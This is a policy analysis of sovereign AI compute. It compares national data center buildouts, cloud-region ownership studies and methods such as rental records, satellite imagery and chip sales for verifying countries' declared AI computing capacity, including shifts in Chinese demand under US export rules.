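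China has the most domestic AI computing capacity outside the US, with about 15% of the performance covered by *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compared with 75% for the US. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, hosts 81,000 H100-equivalents and may grow to 141,000 by early 2028. The data center has about as much computing capacity as the cluster ByteDance planned to rent in Malaysia, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts it at 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, Colossus 2.

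| Buildout | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 MW, 253,000 H100-equivalents | Under construction |
| Stargate UAE, full size | 1 GW, 2 million H100-equivalents | Projected for 2028 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 500 MW, first 18,000 GB300s | Announced |
| EU gigafactories | Up to five sites, about 100,000 chips each | Proposed in 2025 |
| France | €109 billion | Announced in 2025 |
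| South Korea | Over 260,000 chips | Announced in 2025 |
| India | Over 38,000 chips | Available through private providers |
| AIST, Japan | 6,128 H200s | Running |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 H100-equivalents | Running |

The table mixes megawatts, euros and chips because the announcements do, and nobody should add it up.

China's computing target shows that an official figure can mean little without a definition. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the government aimed to reach 300 exaflops of national capacity in 2025, or 300 billion billion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. An H100's ordinary 32-bit units do about 67 trillion of these per second, so the target would equal about 4.5 million H100s. Its specialized units do about 495 trillion per second on a shortened version of the same format, which would reduce the equivalent to about 600,000 H100s. The target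 may also include ordinary processors that are of little use for AI.

### Who runs the sovereign sites?

"Sovereign" has no agreed meaning. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to "managed interdependence with foreign providers". CSET notes that a state can seek control over some parts of the technology while relying on foreigners for others.

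*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), a study from the universities of Oxford and Aalto, has the most useful definition of compute sovereignty for the cross-check. The definition covers how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies supply the chips. The study examined nine public cloud providers that together have about 70% of the world market.

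According to ITPro's summary of the results, *So much for data sovereignty*, the nine providers had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large connected data centers, and 132 of these had AI accelerators. The 132 were in 33 countries, but only the US, China and a handful of European countries had regions owned by their own companies. American firms ran 87 of the regions and Chinese firms 39, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Since only 26 of the regions were in the US, American firms must have run at least 61 abroad.

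Counting cloud regions gives a small one in Johannesburg the same weight as a huge one in Virginia. The study also left out neoclouds and other smaller firms. An earlier census by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins covered six providers instead of nine, so comparing the two totals would not show whether foreign ownership was rising or falling.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, took a different approach and collected 775 data center projects outside the US, existing and planned, up to the third quarter of 2024. They weighted them by investment because few projects publish their chip numbers:

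| Operator | Share of all investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| American | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic (not American or Chinese) | 11% | 19% |
| Not identified | 36% | 25% |

About three-quarters of the investment with a known operator went to projects run by American firms. The true share could be quite different, because more than a third of the investment had no known operator and public information on Chinese projects is scarce. Even so, the high American share is notable because the researchers had asked specifically about "sovereign compute projects" in each country. They warn governments that a domestic data center doesn't guarantee control if a foreign company runs it. Foreign operation helps the cross-check, though, because the company may keep rental records that the host government can't rewrite.

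Britain is an extreme case. The Oxford Martin School says that the UK hosts around 4% of the world's AI compute but has sovereign control over only around 0.1%. It doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the 40-to-1 ratio is at best rough.

Stargate, the UAE's flagship AI data center, is harder to classify. G42 probably owns the chips, The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Oracle will operate them, and Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user. If compute is assigned to the user's state, almost all of Stargate's would count as American. At full size, Stargate would hold about twice as much compute as Chinese companies are thought to rent worldwide.

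China could benefit from that, because it has few independent records of American compute, and an Emirati owner with a contract for OpenAI's use of 2 million H100-equivalents would be an important source. But the UAE is a close partner of the US, and G42 is hardly independent of the government in Abu Dhabi, so the host's inventory and the owner's records might not be two separate pieces of evidence. When a host state builds a national champion to run its data centers, the check can lose one of the three sets of figures even while the state attracts foreign tenants.

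### What sovereign-cloud products hide

American cloud companies have responded to these worries with new products. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed offers from NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found that these offers increase domestic control over computing infrastructure and data, but often change the form of a country's dependence on foreign companies.

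Cloud products that keep data in the customer's country, or prevent the provider's American staff from accessing it, don't necessarily affect the check, because the comparison can be made from bills alone. A provider can bar its engineers in Seattle from a French hospital's files and still bill the hospital for using 500 chips.

The US government could probably still obtain that bill. According to *Sovereign Compute*, a newsletter essay, Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee to keep data from US authorities, even data stored in France under a sovereign offering. That testimony makes European buyers look for more isolated options.

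Google sells such a product. According to Lawfare, its air-gapped cloud is designed to run indefinitely without a connection to Google or the public internet. Google would presumably know what it had supplied, but unlike in an ordinary cloud rental, it would have no automatic way to see how many chips were busy or who was using them. If a local firm ran the system and rented it to several tenants, only that firm would know their names.

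When European governments rent computing from European companies, the records survive, but European firms hold them. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded a €180 million sovereign-cloud contract to four groups, including ones with France's OVHcloud and Germany's STACKIT, according to Perera. *European Digital Sovereignty* predicts that a planned EU law will favor European providers in public purchasing. If the EU declared its compute as a bloc, these firms' records would be weaker evidence about its declarations. If each member declared separately, a German provider could still supply useful evidence about a French customer. Beijing might also trust OVHcloud's records of American customers more than Microsoft's.

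### Finding and counting owned data centers

A data center that a state owns does not appear in cloud providers' rental records, but inspectors have other ways to find it. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news, social media and satellite images, then estimates their power and compute from the images and building permits. By September 2026 it covered just 86 sites, which held about 44% of the world's AI compute.

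These methods work less well when the compute is rented in someone else's data center. A satellite image of a data center in Johor looks the same whether the tenant is ByteDance or a Japanese bank. A state that replaces 30,000 rented chips in five countries with one large building at home may therefore make its compute easier to count.

Chinese chips make this even easier because they use more power. Horinger has 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The first phase of Stargate UAE is supposed to need 0.8 kilowatts, so a Chinese site with the same computing power would draw more than two and a half times as much electricity.

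The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as one of several tools for verifying AI agreements, since company publications can't be the only source. But satellite images have clear limits. Epoch AI's data leave out more than half of the world's compute, and a system the size of Japan's 6,128 H200s could fit in an ordinary-looking building. Images also don't show who uses a site. Even for Stargate UAE, one of the most publicized data centers in the world, Epoch AI says only that G42 "likely" owns the chips.

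Chip sales offer another way to count owned capacity, because nearly all of these buildouts outside China depend on American chips. This method works less well in China, where smuggled chips make up roughly a third of the country's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### Where Chinese demand may go after November 2026

Coverage is most likely to fall soon in China, and US policy would be a major cause. If BIS refuses licenses under the November rule, Chinese companies that rent chips abroad will have to look for compute elsewhere.

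The rule also binds non-American providers, which already supplied most of the documented leases, so switching to them wouldn't help customers avoid it. Moving to Hong Kong wouldn't help either, because the rule treats it as part of China, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). If demand shifts to new countries, the Commerce Secretary can add them to the five that already need licenses for all advanced chips.

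Some providers may ignore the rule, especially if they have all the chips they need for the next few years. They would be unlikely to report their Chinese customers, so the rentals would continue without a record that the check could use. This is the worst way for coverage to fall, because the chips would also be missing from China's domestic inventory.

Providers with Huawei chips would depend less on the US government's goodwill, but the supply of these chips is small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps around 1% as much by 2028 without foreign memory chips. It also estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of memory chips in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of NVIDIA's.

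The same shortage limits how much computing Chinese companies could move back to China. Replacing the roughly one million H100-equivalents they rent abroad would take 12 more data centers the size of Horinger and about 2.1 gigawatts of power. China can build power stations quickly, but Huawei would struggle to supply enough chips to fill the data centers.

American chips could fill China's own data centers sooner than Huawei's could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exports of 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is no faster than an H100 by the TPP measure, so 3 million of them would provide about three times the computing power Chinese companies are thought to rent abroad. The Council used the figure to argue against loosening export controls, not to forecast what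 BIS will approve. But sales on that scale would reduce the coverage of cloud providers' records far more than Huawei's chips could in the same period.
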